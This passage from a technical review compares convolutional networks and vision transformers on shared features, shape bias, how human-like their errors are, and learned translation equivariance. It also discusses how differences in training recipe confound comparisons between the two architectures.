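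*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) matches features directly by training one dictionary code that can reconstruct the activations of several vision models. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides the dictionary into shared and private features. The shared features include clouds, children and the overall layout of an image, while the private features depend strongly on the model.

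A shared dictionary can show that models represent the same features, but not that they arrange those features in the same geometry. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, each model has its own decoder, which assigns each feature a direction in that model's activation space. Two features could be perpendicular in one model and 20° apart in another, and the same code would still fit both models. Features private to one model also cannot be attributed to architecture when the models were trained differently.

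### Shape, texture and human errors

The preference for textures in ResNet-50's middle layers fits an older finding about behaviour. When an image combines the shape of a cat with the texture of an elephant, standard CNNs tend to answer "elephant", while people tend to answer "cat". *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) tested four ViTs and one ResNet on such images. The ViTs had a higher shape bias than the ResNet, meaning that of the answers matching either the shape or the texture, a larger share matched the shape.

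Tuli and colleagues also compared the networks' errors with those of people. Accurate classifiers often agree even if their errors are unrelated, so they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. For example, two classifiers that are each right 80% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25. By this measure, the ViTs' errors were more like human errors than the ResNet's were.

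The order reversed on a finer measure, which sorts errors by the true category and the category chosen instead. The 16 image categories allow 240 such kinds of error, such as calling a car a truck, and the ResNet's errors were distributed across them more like people's than the ViTs' were. Shape bias leaves out most of these errors because it is calculated only from answers that match the shape or the texture. The evidence therefore supports the claim that these ViTs prefer shape more strongly, but not the broader claim that they see more like people.

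A CNN's preference for texture over shape also depends on the training images, so it is not a fixed consequence of convolution. Tuli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet and a vision transformer on images they had rotated, blurred, recoloured or otherwise altered. Shape bias rose in both networks, but the ResNet's errors became less like human errors.

### How well trained networks respect translation

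CNNs might be expected to respect translation better than ViTs, since convolution builds the symmetry in. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, tested this on 410 trained image classifiers. Let T_t x be the image x after a shift of t pixels, and let f be the network's output scores. The Lie derivative for translation is the rate at which the scores change as the shift begins:

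Lf(x) = d/dt f(T_t x) at t = 0.

Gruver and colleagues computed the local equivariance error from the rate at which each of a classifier's scores changes as the image shifts. If a shift of 0.1 pixels changes a score by 0.02, the rate for that score is about 0.2 per pixel. They averaged the squared rates over outputs and images, so a classifier whose scores do not change under small shifts has an error of zero.

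More accurate models had lower errors. Among models of similar accuracy, CNNs and ViTs did not differ significantly, and many ViTs had lower errors than many CNNs. A weakness of this definition of error is that doubling all the scores quadruples the error without changing any prediction. But the trends were similar for two other measures, one of which was how often the predicted class stayed the same after a shift.

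CNNs do not respect translation exactly, mainly because of aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the available pixels looks like a coarser one. Suppose a row of activations alternates 1, −1, 1, −1, and the next layer keeps every second value. The result is all 1s, but if the row shifts by one pixel, the result is all −1s. The shift should have moved the pattern by half a step on the coarser grid, but it changed the sign of every value.

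Nonlinear functions cause aliasing even when resolution stays the same. A ReLU adds a component with twice the frequency of the original wave. This component is useful for modular addition, but its frequency can be too high for the pixels to represent. For example, a wave with three cycles across eight pixels produces one with six cycles. Eight pixels can represent at most four, so the new wave looks like one with two cycles. When the image moves a fraction of a pixel to the right, this apparent wave moves three times as far to the left.

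After a shift of exactly one pixel, the apparent wave has moved three pixels to the left. Its cycle is four pixels long, so this looks the same as one pixel to the right, which is correct. Tests that use only whole-pixel shifts therefore miss the problem. In one dimension, Gruver and colleagues' theorem gives the squared error from aliasing as

(2πv)² Σₙ Hₙ² (Alias(n) − n)²,

where v is the speed of the shift, Hₙ is the strength of frequency n, and Alias(n) is the frequency that n appears to have. In the example, Alias(6) is −2, where the minus sign stands for the reversed direction. Frequencies that the pixels can represent add nothing to the error.

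The Lie derivative obeys the chain rule, so one can divide a network's equivariance error among its layers. In CNNs, much of the error came from nonlinear functions and reductions in resolution. In ViTs, the largest contribution came from the initial split into patches, and the rest was spread fairly evenly across the other nonlinear layers. The two architectures therefore share some sources of error, although they treat position differently.

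Changes in training can reduce the error as much as changes in architecture. One architectural change, blurring activations before reducing their resolution to remove the frequencies that would alias, lowered the error of a ResNet-50. Better augmentation or more training data lowered the error of ResNeXt-50, a closely related CNN, by a similar amount. The ResNeXt-50 comparison is more informative than the survey of 410 models because the architecture stayed the same.

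A learned symmetry is less dependable than an exact one. Gruver and colleagues found that both CNNs and ViTs had larger equivariance errors on test images than on training images, and still larger ones on unfamiliar medical images. Learned equivariance also seems to have room for improvement on ordinary photographs. In *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026) adjusted the weights of pretrained ViTs and ResNets towards equivariance, which reduced the equivariance error and improved results on ImageNet.

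Later work disputes the use of the Lie derivative for hidden layers, because it requires assuming how their features should change when the input does. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, tested a version of the error on networks that process sets of points. An exactly rotation-equivariant network had the highest error, 1.00, while an untrained network had the lowest, 0.25, because its features hardly responded to the input at all. This criticism affects how the error is divided among layers more than it affects the main comparison of classifiers, whose class scores clearly should not change when the image shifts.

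Schlesinger and colleagues instead calculate CKA between a layer's features for original and transformed inputs. When the features should transform by a rotation or reflection, an exactly equivariant layer has a CKA of 1, but a CKA of 1 does not prove equivariance. The exactly equivariant network scored 1 and the untrained one 0.54. Training on rotated inputs, with ten seeds per setting, made the last layer more equivariant for most tasks and architectures, including CNNs and ViTs. Image colourization was an exception. These experiments test rotation, which neither architecture builds in, so they do not change the comparison for translation.

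### Architecture and training recipe change together

Most of these comparisons changed more than convolution and attention.

| Comparison | Other differences between the CNNs and the ViTs |
|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | normalization, activation function, use of a class token |
| Tuli and colleagues | model size, length and schedule of fine-tuning |
| Gruver and colleagues | model size, data, augmentation and training method, in varying combinations |

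*Transformation Behavior of Images in Latent Space* (2026) uses three ResNet-50 networks trained with SwAV, MoCoV2 and BT, and two ViTs trained with DINO. All four methods train without labels. Because the ResNets and these ViTs share no training method, analyzing the trained networks cannot separate the effect of attention from the effect of DINO.

The networks being compared often differ in optimizer too. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe training ResNets with Adam as contrary to common practice, which suggests that many published comparisons pair an Adam-trained ViT with an SGD-trained ResNet. The difference in optimizer alone could change the geometry. In an experiment by Ruan and colleagues, replacing Adam with Muon more than tripled the average effective rank of a small ViT's activations.

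Comparisons of trained models can still disprove a general claim. If one ViT preserves translation symmetry better than a CNN of similar accuracy, then convolution does not guarantee better symmetry, however the two networks were trained. But this comparison cannot show that attention caused the ViT's advantage. Matching the models on accuracy does not isolate the effect of attention, because accuracy itself depends on architecture and training. If a ViT needs ten times as many images to match a CNN's accuracy, the two models being compared also differ tenfold in training data.

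Dosovitskiy and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison of performance. They trained ResNets and ViTs on the same images with Adam, the same batch size and the same weight decay, although the learning rate varied with the model. A ResNet-50 did much better than a ViT that used similar compute when both were trained on 9 million images, but the ViT did better with 90 million or more. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026) reports a related pattern among ViTs with and without built-in rotation and reflection symmetry. The symmetry clearly helped with 10% of the training data but made almost no difference with all of it.

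Training both architectures with the same recipe can still give a misleading comparison if the recipe suits one better. A stronger design would train both with each of several recipes and amounts of data, using several random seeds, and measure the same features in all the networks. It should also measure them before training. *REViT-v2* (2026) does this for a ViT with built-in rotation and reflection symmetry, calculating its equivariance error with random weights so that learning cannot contribute. For ordinary CNNs and ViTs, the change in translation equivariance error from before to after training would show how much of their translation symmetry they had learned.
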